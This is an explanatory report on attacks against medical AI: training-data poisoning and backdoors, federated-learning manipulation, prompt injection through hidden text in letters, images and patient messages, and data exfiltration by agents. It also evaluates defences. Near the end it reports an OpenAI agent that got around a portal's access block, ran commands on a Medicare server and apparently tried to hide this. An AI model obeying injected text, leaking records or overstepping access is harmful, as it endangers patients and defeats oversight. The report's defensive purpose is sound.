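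Someone can plant false medical information in the documents a finished tool retrieves, as well as in its training text. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions hidden in such documents are often the more pressing risk for tools already in use.

### Looking for 250 images in a million

A vendor could have experts check a random sample of its training images. If 250 in a million are poisoned, each image drawn has a 99.975% chance of being clean. A sample of 1,000 then has about a 78% chance of being entirely clean (0.99975^1,000) and a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned image. To raise that 22% to 95%, the experts would have to check about 12,000 images, which would take 200 hours at one minute each.

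All this assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned image on sight. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the vendor needs 24,000 images instead of 12,000. The 12,000 images would contain only three poisoned ones on average. If 1% of all labels are wrong by accident, there would also be about 120 accidental errors, and three more wrong labels would hardly stand out. A reviewer might notice a white square on the poisoned images, but would not notice a common left-right marker.

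A vendor can check fewer images if it has reason to suspect one source. Suppose 50 hospitals each supplied 20,000 images and all 250 bad ones came from the same hospital. The bad images make up 1.25% of that hospital's set, so checking about 240 of its images gives a 95% chance of including at least one. If the vendor doesn't know which hospital to suspect, checking 240 images from each brings the total back to 12,000.

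### Models that learn from hospital data

Some hospitals adapt a model they have bought to their own patients or retrain it as new records come in. Abtahi describes a hypothetical hospital that fine-tunes a decision-support tool on 1,000 to 5,000 examples with clinicians' feedback. In this scenario, an insider adds 100 to 200 false examples, and the tool starts to favour a particular drug when a patient's notes contain certain cues.

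The small dataset makes the insider's work easier, but it also helps the auditor. If 150 of 3,000 examples are false, a random check of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a hospital could read all 3,000. Recognizing the false examples is harder, since a preference for one reasonable drug over another looks like ordinary variation between physicians.

Building the model in-house doesn't remove the risk. An insider has the same access to the data. Abtahi points out that a hospital usually has a smaller security team than a large vendor and still relies on outside models and software. Hospital records may also contain text from earlier AI tools. If an AI scribe turns a patient's false history into a tidy note and the hospital later uses its notes to train the scribe, the falsehood enters the training data.

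The starting model may already contain a backdoor, and retraining on clean data does not reliably remove it. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a fairly simple backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect in a model with half a billion adjustable values but only 4% in one three times as large. A backdoor designed to last kept nearly all of its effect in both models.

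### Shared training across hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without handing over patient data. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. The server's operator can't inspect the records, and a dishonest hospital can edit its changes directly without poisoning any records. Abtahi imagines one compromised site among 20 to 50 causing a shared pathology model to misclassify rare cancers at all of them.

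The usual protection is to combine the changes so that outliers have limited influence. Suppose 49 hospitals want to raise one of the model's values by 0.01 and the attacker asks for 5. The average is 0.11, eleven times what the honest hospitals want, but the median is still 0.01. An attacker who knows this will ask for slightly more than the others in every round and stay within the normal range. A tighter limit would catch more of these attempts but also discard honest changes from a children's hospital or a clinic with unusual patients, which may be what the shared model was missing. Abtahi considers the existing methods inadequate against skilled attackers, though the evidence comes from simulations.

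### Whether privacy law gets in the way

Abtahi also argues that privacy law hampers detection. The main example is the campaign in which recruited patients report scripted symptoms. Each visit looks normal, so an investigator has to compare patients with one another. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict such comparisons, and many institutions avoid them for fear of breaking the rules. The hospital may then be unable to justify an investigation, because the evidence it needs would only emerge by investigating.

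The same paper gives the counterargument that both laws allow hospitals, under certain conditions, to process data for health care operations and legitimate security purposes. Abtahi concludes that the difficulties are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", but adds that this is an interpretation, not legal advice. A hospital would have to write down its purpose, set up a formal monitoring programme and avoid singling out patients unfairly.

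Privacy rules don't prevent every check for poisoned data. A reviewer can check whether an X-ray matches its label without knowing the patient's name, and a vendor can count how many images each hospital sent without comparing patients. Privacy rules matter most for scripted visits and for shared training, which is designed to keep records apart. For a vendor that holds a million de-identified scans, cost is probably the bigger obstacle.

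### Provenance records, model comparison and medical checks

Data provenance is a record of where each training item came from, who changed it and when. A vendor that found one bad scan could use it to remove every other scan from the same technician and retrain without them. But provenance doesn't show that the data is accurate. The technician's 250 scans come from a real hospital, a real scanner and an authorised employee. Text from the open web may have no meaningful author to record, and filters have few signs of poisoning to detect. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison as ordinary technical prose, and note that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it.

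The record has to cover the finished model as well as its data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by directly changing 1.1% of its internal values, while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. Even a flawless record of the training data would not have shown this change. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers commonly share trained models and build on each other's, so a model may pass through several groups before it reaches a vendor. A hospital's contract determines whether it can demand any of these records.

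Comparing models can reveal poisoning without knowledge of the training data. Abtahi proposes running the current model alongside its earlier versions and other vendors' models, and looking for disagreements that cluster in one patient group or begin at one date. A poisoned update would differ from the version before it, but so would a genuine improvement, and someone has to tell the two apart. If the models disagreed on 4% of cases, which by Abtahi's figures is roughly how often expert radiologists disagree, a hospital with 50,000 scans a year would have 2,000 disagreements. A backdoor triggered 20 times would increase that number by 1%.

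Two vendors may also have built on the same poisoned foundation model, so their products could agree on the wrong answer. A backdoor causes no disagreement until its trigger appears. Abtahi presents the method as a proposal that nobody has yet validated in clinical use, and lists how much computing it needs and how many alerts it produces as open questions.

Alber and colleagues checked their models' output against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful statements and that 81.3% of its alarms were correct. It therefore missed about one harmful statement in 12, and nearly one alarm in five was false. Harmful statements are probably rarer in daily use than in a test with poisoned models, so a larger share of the alarms would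 be false.

Some image tools allow a similar check. Abtahi gives the example of Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial points and 8 measurements. This makes an anatomically impossible result easy to spot, but the check would miss a wrong result that is anatomically possible.

The knowledge graph has the same weakness. It can be used to reject the claim that warfarin is safe with a drug that makes it dangerous, but not to catch a discharge summary that lists a patient's warfarin dose as 5 mg when the ward had reduced it to 3 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so the error can only be found by checking the patient's own record.

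## Hidden instructions and false content in what a language model reads

An attacker can put a wrong warfarin dose into a discharge summary without changing the model or its training data, by adding a sentence to a document that the AI tool reads. The sentence might tell the tool to report a different dose, or it might state the wrong dose as a fact. The first case is prompt injection, in which a language model treats text or image content as an instruction although it is only data.

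### Why the model cannot separate orders from data

When a clerk types a patient's name into a search form, well-written software passes the name to the database separately from the command, so the database won't run the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the ward's notes and a letter from another hospital as one sequence of text fragments, with no separate slot for commands, and predicts the next fragment from the whole sequence.

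Developers add markers that show where the vendor's instructions end, and they train models to give those instructions more weight than other text. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the rest of the text, and the model learns the weighting from examples, so it can fail. The model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a record. A discharge summary has to include a request to repeat a clotting test on Friday, for example, and a sentence aimed at the software can look much like one aimed at the next doctor.

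Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that any input to a running model, including invisible characters, image files and their metadata, can carry an instruction. They expect the problem to last, because a model that follows an injected instruction is doing what its developer trained it to do.

### One sentence in a referral letter

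Suppose somebody with access to the referring clinic's letter about the patient on warfarin added a sentence in white type on the white page. The sentence is an instruction for any software that summarises the record to list her dose as 5 mg, although the ward has since reduced it to 3 mg.

Staff who open the letter see nothing unusual. The hospital's software extracts the text, without its colour, so that the tool can search it. When the physician presses the button, the tool searches for documents about the patient's illness and medicines and finds the letter, because it mentions warfarin. The software pastes the passage, with its instruction to list 5 mg, into the prompt alongside the ward's notes, which give 3 mg. If the model follows the instruction, the draft shows 5 mg in an ordinary medication list and doesn't mention the letter.

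The attack can fail at several points. The search may not fetch the letter, or the software may cut it into passages and leave the hostile one out. The model may also rely on the ward's notes instead. If the search fetches the hostile passage for 40% of requests and the model follows it in half of those, 20% of drafts will contain the wrong dose. The main medical studies all start with the hostile text already in the prompt, so they measure only how often the model follows it. Because this tool only writes drafts, the wrong dose goes no further unless the physician signs the draft. A tool that can place orders could do more damage.

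### Altered messages from patients

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated patients asking a chatbot for treatment advice. They wrote 12 scenarios in which an attacker tried to make the chatbot recommend treatments ranging from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without hostile text, for a total of 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

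In the injected dialogues, software added the hostile text to the patient's message before the model received it. The text was tailored to the patient's details in the milder scenarios and cited invented guidelines and research reviews in the most dangerous ones. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and in four of the controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite recommended it in every injected dialogue. Claude-3-haiku recommended it in 30 of 36, and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still recommended the unsafe treatment in 75 of the 108 injected dialogues.

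The study's overall count is safer to use than its figures by harm level. The paper lists five scenarios with extremely high harm and four with high harm, which should give 45 and 36 injected dialogues respectively, but it reports 36 for extremely high harm and 45 for high harm.

In October 2025 the researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three then-flagship models. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These results show that the attack was possible on strong models, but fifteen runs of a single scenario can't give a reliable success rate for medical questions in general.

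This second test assumes a compromised browser, in which malicious code adds hidden text to the user's message before it leaves the computer. An attacker with that access could often change the answer on the screen instead, but changing the message may work better because the model's later replies then support the bad advice. Both tests altered the user's own message, so neither measures how well a sentence in a letter would work.

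### Words inside an image

Many language models now also accept images and can read any words in them. Clusmann and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to describe 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT and ultrasound scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They then tried 594 attacks in which they placed an instruction to describe the organ as healthy in the accompanying message, in the image itself or in another image sent just before. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

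| Model | Unaltered input | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

An attacker could write the instruction in dark grey on the black background of a scan, where a person would hardly notice it. With GPT-4o and Reka Core, this worked about as well as clearly visible text. It worked less well with the two Claude models. The miss rate fell from 69% with visible text to 14% with dark grey text in one, and from 58% to 33% in the other.

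These models would have been poor diagnostic tools even without an attacker, since they missed between 17% and 41% of lesions that specialists considered highly suspicious. But the attack was far easier than the pixel attacks on X-ray models because it required only the ability to add text to a picture, without a copy of the model or any calculation. Checking a scanner's digital signature would reveal the added words, but this wouldn't work for unsigned images from outside practices.

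The researchers tried to stop the attacks by adding a reminder about ethical standards to the prompt, by having a second copy of the model check for malicious content, and by combining the two. None of these defenses worked for three of the models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reminder cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### Attack success and harm to the patient

Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean serious harm, because the aim may be minor. If a hostile document makes a model cite a fake guideline but the model still recommends the right dose, the attack has partly worked, but the patient is probably safe.

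*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures the two separately. Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 contain an attack, and the rest are ordinary or ambiguous medical questions. The hostile text is in the user's query in 644 of the attacks and in an accompanying document, such as a false guideline update, in the other 582. Another language model rates each answer for harm from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counts as a successful attack, and 3 or more counts as severe harm.

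They tested 13 models, all from before 2026. The table gives results for four of them without added defence. MedGemma and Meditron have extra medical training.

| Model | Query: attack success | Query: severe harm | Document: attack success | Document: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
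| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Most successful attacks that placed hostile text in the query also caused severe harm, but many that placed it in a document affected only the answer's framing, citations or format. If a vendor published only the 53.1% for Qwen, it would exaggerate the danger to patients, but publishing only the 7.8% would hide the fact that hostile documents had affected half the answers.

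For all 13 models, severe harm was more common when the attack was in the query than when it was in a document. This is somewhat reassuring for the discharge tool, because an outsider can write a letter but not the vendor's prompt. The size of the difference is uncertain, though. The query and document attacks came from different sets of questions, so the researchers did not compare the same sentence in both places. The judge also gave no usable rating in about 27% of cases, and the researchers counted these as the worst outcome. For Qwen, no more than 7.8% of the document ratings can have been unusable, so this rule may have raised its query figure more than its document figure. Each figure in the table is also based on only about 65 cases.

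Some evidence suggests that newer models resist hostile documents better. In October 2026, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner ran all 582 document attacks on Qwen3.8-27B in *The Model Knows Better*. Of its answers, 28.9% scored 2 or more, compared with 53% to 61% for the three Qwen-2.5 models in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and numbers of cases. Qwen3.8-27B is the newest model in any of these medical injection tests, which do not include the leading commercial models of 2026.

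### False statements without an instruction

The referral letter could also just say that the patient takes 5 mg of warfarin. A filter that looks for instructions would find none.

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how often models accept false medical claims. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the team's institution, Mount Sinai, the researchers added one invented recommendation to real discharge summaries, collected health myths from Reddit, and used 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this. The release gives nine models and over a million prompts, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center and most other accounts give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

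The models accepted false claims about a third of the time, according to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*. The rate was 46% when the claim was in formal clinical language and about 9% when it was in the casual style of Reddit. The models made these errors even though the basic prompts asked them to identify false content, according to Science-Based Medicine.

Live Science attributes the gap between the discharge summaries and the Reddit posts to style, and reports that the same claims appeared in both. Mount Sinai's description suggests that the claims differed. If so, content may explain part of the gap, since a model has probably seen many rebuttals of a popular myth but none of a recommendation the researchers had just invented.

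Accounts of the study also disagree about appeals to authority. Live Science reports that models became more sceptical when a claim came with a senior clinician's endorsement. HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that most kinds of faulty argument made models more sceptical, but that appeals to authority made them more likely to accept a claim. The second account fits better with Sakib and colleagues' finding that a note citing a consensus of specialists was especially hard to defend against.

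False content may also come from a physician's honest mistake. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave a model each case alone, with an expert's assessment, and with a poor assessment, and ran each version 20 times. Expert assessments steered the model toward accurate recommendations, while poor ones steered it toward harmful ones. A physician who enters a wrong working diagnosis may therefore find that the tool appears to confirm it.

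### Advertisements

Even true and clearly labelled text can influence a model. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a second study by Omar's group, from November 2026. The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies 33 physician-written cases, either alone or directly after a real drug advertisement, and analysed 258,559 responses. When the models had to choose among four named drugs, they picked the advertised one in 35.0% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

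That is a net shift of about one recommendation in eight. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that in four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to always being chosen. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*, which cites an earlier version of the research, adds that Google's models shifted most and Anthropic's comparatively little.

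The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among acceptable treatments, so the harm to any one patient may be slight. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Over 10,000 recommendations, a shift of this size would give the maker of the advertised drug about 1,260 more recommendations for its product. The study did not measure whether prescriptions changed.

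A physician could hardly detect the advertisement's influence from a single answer, because the recommended drug would be reasonable. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a set of free-text responses. A vendor could find the effect by running the same cases with and without the advertisement and comparing how often each drug is recommended. It could also prevent the effect by keeping promotional text out of the prompt.

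### Marking, filtering and training

The simplest defences change the prompt. A vendor can put markers around the notes and letters, warn the model not to follow instructions inside them, or repeat the task after them. A filter, often a smaller model, can block or remove incoming text that looks like an injection. A developer can also train the model on examples in which the data contains a hostile instruction and the correct response ignores it.

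Sakib and colleagues compared these defences on 591 questions from the American medical licensing examination. They appended a passage arguing for a wrong answer to each patient's record. Two of their eight types of attack used orders to the model, and the other six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study. The table shows how often an attack turned a correct answer into the one the attacker wanted.

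| Defence | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| Markers around the record | 30.3% | 53.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 51.0% |
| Task repeated after the record | 23.6% | 52.6% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter that blocks the record | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter that removes passages | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist | not tested | 48.9% |
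| Checking judgements against findings | 4.1% | 5.6% |

Markers didn't help, and the filters helped mainly against passages that contained instructions. PromptArmor flagged none of the hostile texts from *MPIB* or from another medical benchmark, because those texts use persuasion rather than instructions. A filter that blocks the whole record also leaves the physician without a summary, so an attacker could trigger the filter to disable the tool for a particular patient.

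Training helped little here and reduced accuracy on unaltered questions from 83.2% to 76.5%. This result comes from only one trained model, and a commercial developer may get better results with a different method.

Warnings have worked better in some other tests. In a 2025 Mount Sinai study, models gave detailed explanations of diseases and tests that the researchers had made up. The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn* reports that a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half. The *MPIB* results are less consistent. With Qwen-2.5-72B, firmer instructions from the vendor reduced the rate of severe harm caused by hostile documents from 7.8% to 1.6%, a difference of about four cases. With the small Llama-3.1-8B, they increased the rate for hostile queries from 76.1% to 86.6%.

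A stronger defence can also make a model refuse harmless questions. When Lee, Jang and Choi combined two filters, Meditron-70B's refusal rate for such questions rose from 16.0% to 33.6%. The same combination barely changed Qwen-2.5-72B's rate, so a vendor has to test a defence on the exact model it sells.

### Checking a record's judgements against its findings

The last row of the table shows the defence that Sakib and colleagues proposed. After a model had followed a hostile passage, they asked it in a separate check to compare the passage with the patient's findings, and it rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases.

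Their example is a newborn whose mother has HIV. The correct treatment is a preventive drug, but an injected note claims that experts agree on reassurance alone, and the system changes its answer. The defence then works in four steps:

1. A small model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. It classes the injected note as a judgement.
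2. A larger model checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. If one does, the larger model compares every judgement with the findings alone, so the injected note can't serve as evidence for itself.
4. The software removes the judgements that fail and asks the system again. In the example, it returns to the preventive drug.

The defence was designed for systems in which several copies of a language model play different specialists and discuss a case. Because every copy reads the same record, the discussion may not expose a false note in it. With Llama, attacks on one such system succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 52.2% for a single model. The defence also works with a single model and costs about $2 per 1,000 records at public prices.

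All the attackers in the table wrote their text once, without knowing about the defence. In further tests, attackers who knew how it worked and, for instance, disguised a recommendation as a finding succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. Attackers who could see each answer and rewrite their text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. Somebody who slips a sentence into a referral letter normally can't see the draft it produces, but they could test their text first if they have access to the same product at another hospital.

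The defence also removes correct advice when the checking model doesn't know enough to confirm it. On the licensing questions, a true note from specialists raised accuracy from 89% to 98%, and the defence lowered it to 93%. On the hardest set of questions, the defence reduced accuracy with a true note from 83% to 52%. The loss might be greatest in rare diseases, where a specialist's letter is often the best information in the record. The tests used examination questions, but real records are much longer and contain many more judgements to check.

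The defence would not stop the false warfarin dose, because a statement that the patient takes 5 mg reads as a finding, and findings pass through unchecked. Sakib and colleagues say that false findings have to be checked at their source. For the discharge tool, software without a language model could compare the dose in the draft with the hospital's medication record.

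## AI agents with access to records and orders

An AI agent is a system that carries out steps itself by calling other software, such as a records system. If an agent that drafts discharge summaries can also place orders and send messages, one false sentence in a referral letter could lead it to order 5 mg warfarin tablets and message the patient's family doctor to continue that dose.

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies a system as an agent by its design, regardless of how capable its model is. A system counts if, for example, the result of one step influences the next, or if it calls outside tools as it works. By that standard, Duke's Scout is also an agent, because it searches the record in several steps.

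Most of the research they reviewed took place on benchmarks or other controlled settings, but their literature search ended in October 2025 and hospital use may have advanced since. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the subject, and respondents may have used the word "agent" loosely.

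### One step of an agent

Suppose a physician asks an agent to prepare the discharge of the patient on warfarin. The agent works in a loop:

1. The software gives the model the physician's request, the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools and whatever the agent has read so far. If that includes the altered referral letter, hostile content is already in the prompt.
2. The model plans by writing text, such as a request to search the record for "warfarin". Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
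3. Ordinary software reads this text and makes the call, using the login that the hospital gave the agent. Data and orders leave at this point, because the call may be a search but may also be a message or a prescription.
4. The other system returns a result, and the software adds it to the prompt. Hostile content can enter here as well, since the result may be a letter, a web page or a patient's message.
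5. The model reads the longer prompt and either plans another call or finishes.

An agent may go through this loop 20 times before the physician sees anything. A hostile sentence that it reads in the second round can stay in the prompt for the remaining 18. But in each round, the model's plan is only text before the call, and other software can still refuse to act on it.

### Private data, untrusted content and a channel out

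An agent can leak records to an outsider if it has access to private data, reads text that the outsider can influence, and has a way to send data out. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction to find every patient on the ward who has HIV and email the list to an outside address. An agent that follows the instruction can find the names with its search tool and send them with its email tool, so the attacker doesn't need a hospital login.

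Some of the ways an agent can leak data are hard to recognise. An agent without email could write a report that contains a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the patient's name and diagnosis in the web address. When a physician opens the report, the computer tries to load the image and sends the whole address to the attacker. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested this attack on five models. Three included the link when the attacker could edit the request itself, but none did when the instruction was in a retrieved document.

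Removing any one of the three conditions limits the damage. If the agent can open only the current patient's record, the letter can expose only that patient. If the agent has no email tool and the screen doesn't load outside images, the agent may still collect the list but can't send it through either channel. Untrusted text is the hardest condition to remove, because physicians often want the agent to summarise letters from other hospitals and messages from patients, and an agent that ignored them could miss an allergy.

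Blocking an AI agent from sending data outside the hospital does not prevent hostile text from making it enter a harmful order, such as a wrong warfarin dose. The agent only has to read the text and have permission to change the medication list.

Data can also leak without an attacker. Bettelheim reports that in 2024 an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

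### Controls outside the model

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access needed for its current task. To prepare a discharge, the agent needs to read one patient's record and propose changes to her medication list, but it doesn't need to delete notes, change passwords or search the records of other patients on the ward. The hospital has to work out the right access for every task in advance, and it loses some flexibility because a physician who asks for anything else is refused.

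Limiting the model to one patient's records is strongest if the records system enforces the limit. When the physician opens a chart, the software can attach that patient's number to every call and give the model no way to enter another. A request for other patients' records then fails, however persuasive the letter is. Clinicians sometimes need two records at once, for instance when a newborn's treatment depends on the mother's HIV status, and they would have to open the second one themselves.

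A credential is the digital key a program uses to get access to another system. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and an executive at Imprivata, told Bettelheim that health systems should consider credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time. If the key expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it can't use it that evening. But the agent could still follow malicious instructions in a letter it reads within those 15 minutes. Short time limits also make slow tasks awkward, because a discharge that waits all afternoon for a clotting test needs a new key. A person then has to approve the key, or the software has to issue it automatically, which weakens the control.

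Software without a language model can check each call against fixed rules before carrying it out. A rule might allow only certain tools, only known recipients or only doses within the usual range. A range check would let the false warfarin dose through. A comparison with the medication record would stop it, but would also stop a physician's genuine change to 5 mg until someone had updated the record. These rules all need maintenance. Kearns points out that a list of permitted tools controls only which tools an agent may call, so it would not detect that the operator of a permitted tool had changed what the tool does.

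A stricter method fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Kearns describes a research system called CaMeL, which derives the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so that nothing in a retrieved document can add a step. It solved most tasks on a general test of agents, with provable security but some loss of usefulness. In the discharge example, the letter could no longer make the agent send an email. But the agent might be unable to add a referral when a note showed the patient needed one, and a false dose in the letter could still end up in a step the plan allows.

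Human approval uses up the time that the agent was meant to save. Suppose a hospital discharges 30 patients a day and the agent prepares six actions for each. Checking 180 actions at 20 seconds each takes an hour, and 20 seconds is too short to go back to the notes. If searches run without approval and only two of the six actions are orders or outgoing messages, checking takes 20 minutes. The approval screen should take the patient, drug, dose and recipient directly from the agent's tool call, because a summary by the model could repeat an attacker's false account of the action.

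A complete log records what the agent read, every call with its details, every result and every approval. The hospital can use it to trace a wrong order back to the letter that caused it and to find other patients whose records contain the same text, but the log doesn't stop an attack. Because the log also holds copies of patient data, the hospital has to protect it like the record itself. It also has to pay someone to review the log.

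### A test on synthetic patient records

Kearns tested several of these controls together in May and June 2026 on an application that writes hospital reports. The patient records were synthetic, but the chest X-rays were real and came from a research collection. In some cases the report also had to state whether the patient had Covid-19.

In the original design, one agent had access to every tool. The application built the prompt from copies of the data held on the user's computer, where a user with the right software could edit them. All requests also shared one conversation, so a hostile request could bring up another patient's report.

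The redesign divided the work among four agents. One chose the steps without seeing patient data, one fetched the patient's record, one analysed the X-ray and one wrote the report. The X-ray agent looked up similar images and ran Covid-Net, a separate image-reading model. The server built every prompt. Each agent started with no earlier conversation and could call only the tools on a list. A filter screened the text of each request for signs of injection.

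Kearns attacked both designs with five small commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 500 trials. Editing the request on its way to the server worked in 59% of trials on the original design. Kearns did not run this attack on the redesign because its server no longer used the user's copy. The other attacks placed text in a free-text field of the record or in a stored X-ray entry that the search returned. The table shows how many succeeded.

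| Attacker's aim | Trials per design | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 result, through the record | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the Covid-19 result, through an X-ray entry | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The three remaining disclosures revealed hidden instructions, the list of tools or technical details, but no patient records. The tool misuse results are the best argument for controls outside the model. In six of the seven trials where the redesign prevented misuse, the model still attempted the forbidden call, and the list of permitted tools blocked it.

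The redesign did little to stop attempts to change the Covid-19 result through the record. The report-writing agent needs to read the clinical notes and state a result, so its permissions allowed everything the attacker asked for. Two fake notes from physicians that dictated a Covid-19 probability worked with all five models in both designs. The filter let both notes through and rejected only two of the 20 record attacks, which were crude commands to override earlier instructions.

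Kearns suggests that ordinary software should write Covid-Net's result into the report after the language model has finished, and flag any sentence that contradicts that result. The experiment did not test this. A discharge agent could similarly copy the warfarin dose from the medication record into the order without passing it through the model.

With the added security, the median report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. Its cost rose by at most 20% for four of the models, and by 51% for the smallest model on Covid-19 reports, to about 1.7 cents. Across 800 reports generated without attacks, the share that were accurate and complete rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task.

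A vendor starting from a safer design would probably gain less, because the original design was unusually exposed. Kearns, who works for a partner of the company behind the development platform, was the only person to score the attacks and knew which design had produced each result. The attacks were grouped by aim only after the results were in. Each attack ran once per model, and no attacker adapted to the defences. Larger models might respond differently.

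The experiment also can't show which control stopped the most attacks. Of the 43 attacks that succeeded on the original design and failed on the redesign, the logs show that the list of permitted tools stopped six and the filter stopped at most six. Another check, on the agents' output, did not log its decisions, so what stopped the other 31 is unknown.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

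In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Researchers used the portal to get aggregate figures, and it was an outdated system separate from the rest of Medicare, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was not a patient record system, and the agent was not a clinical tool.

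Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then turned to the Medicare portal.

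OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the model had sent commands through the portal's public interface and got the server to run them without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence then available showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

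None of these accounts mentions a hostile document or an outside attacker. The portal blocked the agent's access to certain information, and the agent got around the block while working on an ordinary research question. A filter for injected instructions would not have helped. Hospitals also run old systems, and an agent inside the network might find similar weaknesses in them. Network rules that let the agent connect only to the systems its task requires would reduce that risk.

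The case is weak evidence about how a hospital's own agent would behave, because the agent involved could use the open internet and lacked safeguards that a commercial product would normally have. It also can't be used to estimate how often such breaches would occur in a hospital, because OpenAI found this one in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a discharge agent does very different work.

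The incident is stronger evidence of how long a breach can go unnoticed. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first dealt with it the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

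The agent also appeared to try to hide what it had done, according to a Cloud Security Alliance account that Bettelheim cites. The published extracts of OpenAI's email do not mention this. If the account is correct, that is a reason to have separate software write an agent's log and to bar the agent from changing it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet in an unintended way, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That monitoring covers models in training at OpenAI, so a hospital that runs an agent on its own records needs someone who can see what the agent is doing and stop it.

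## Whether physicians notice a manipulated system

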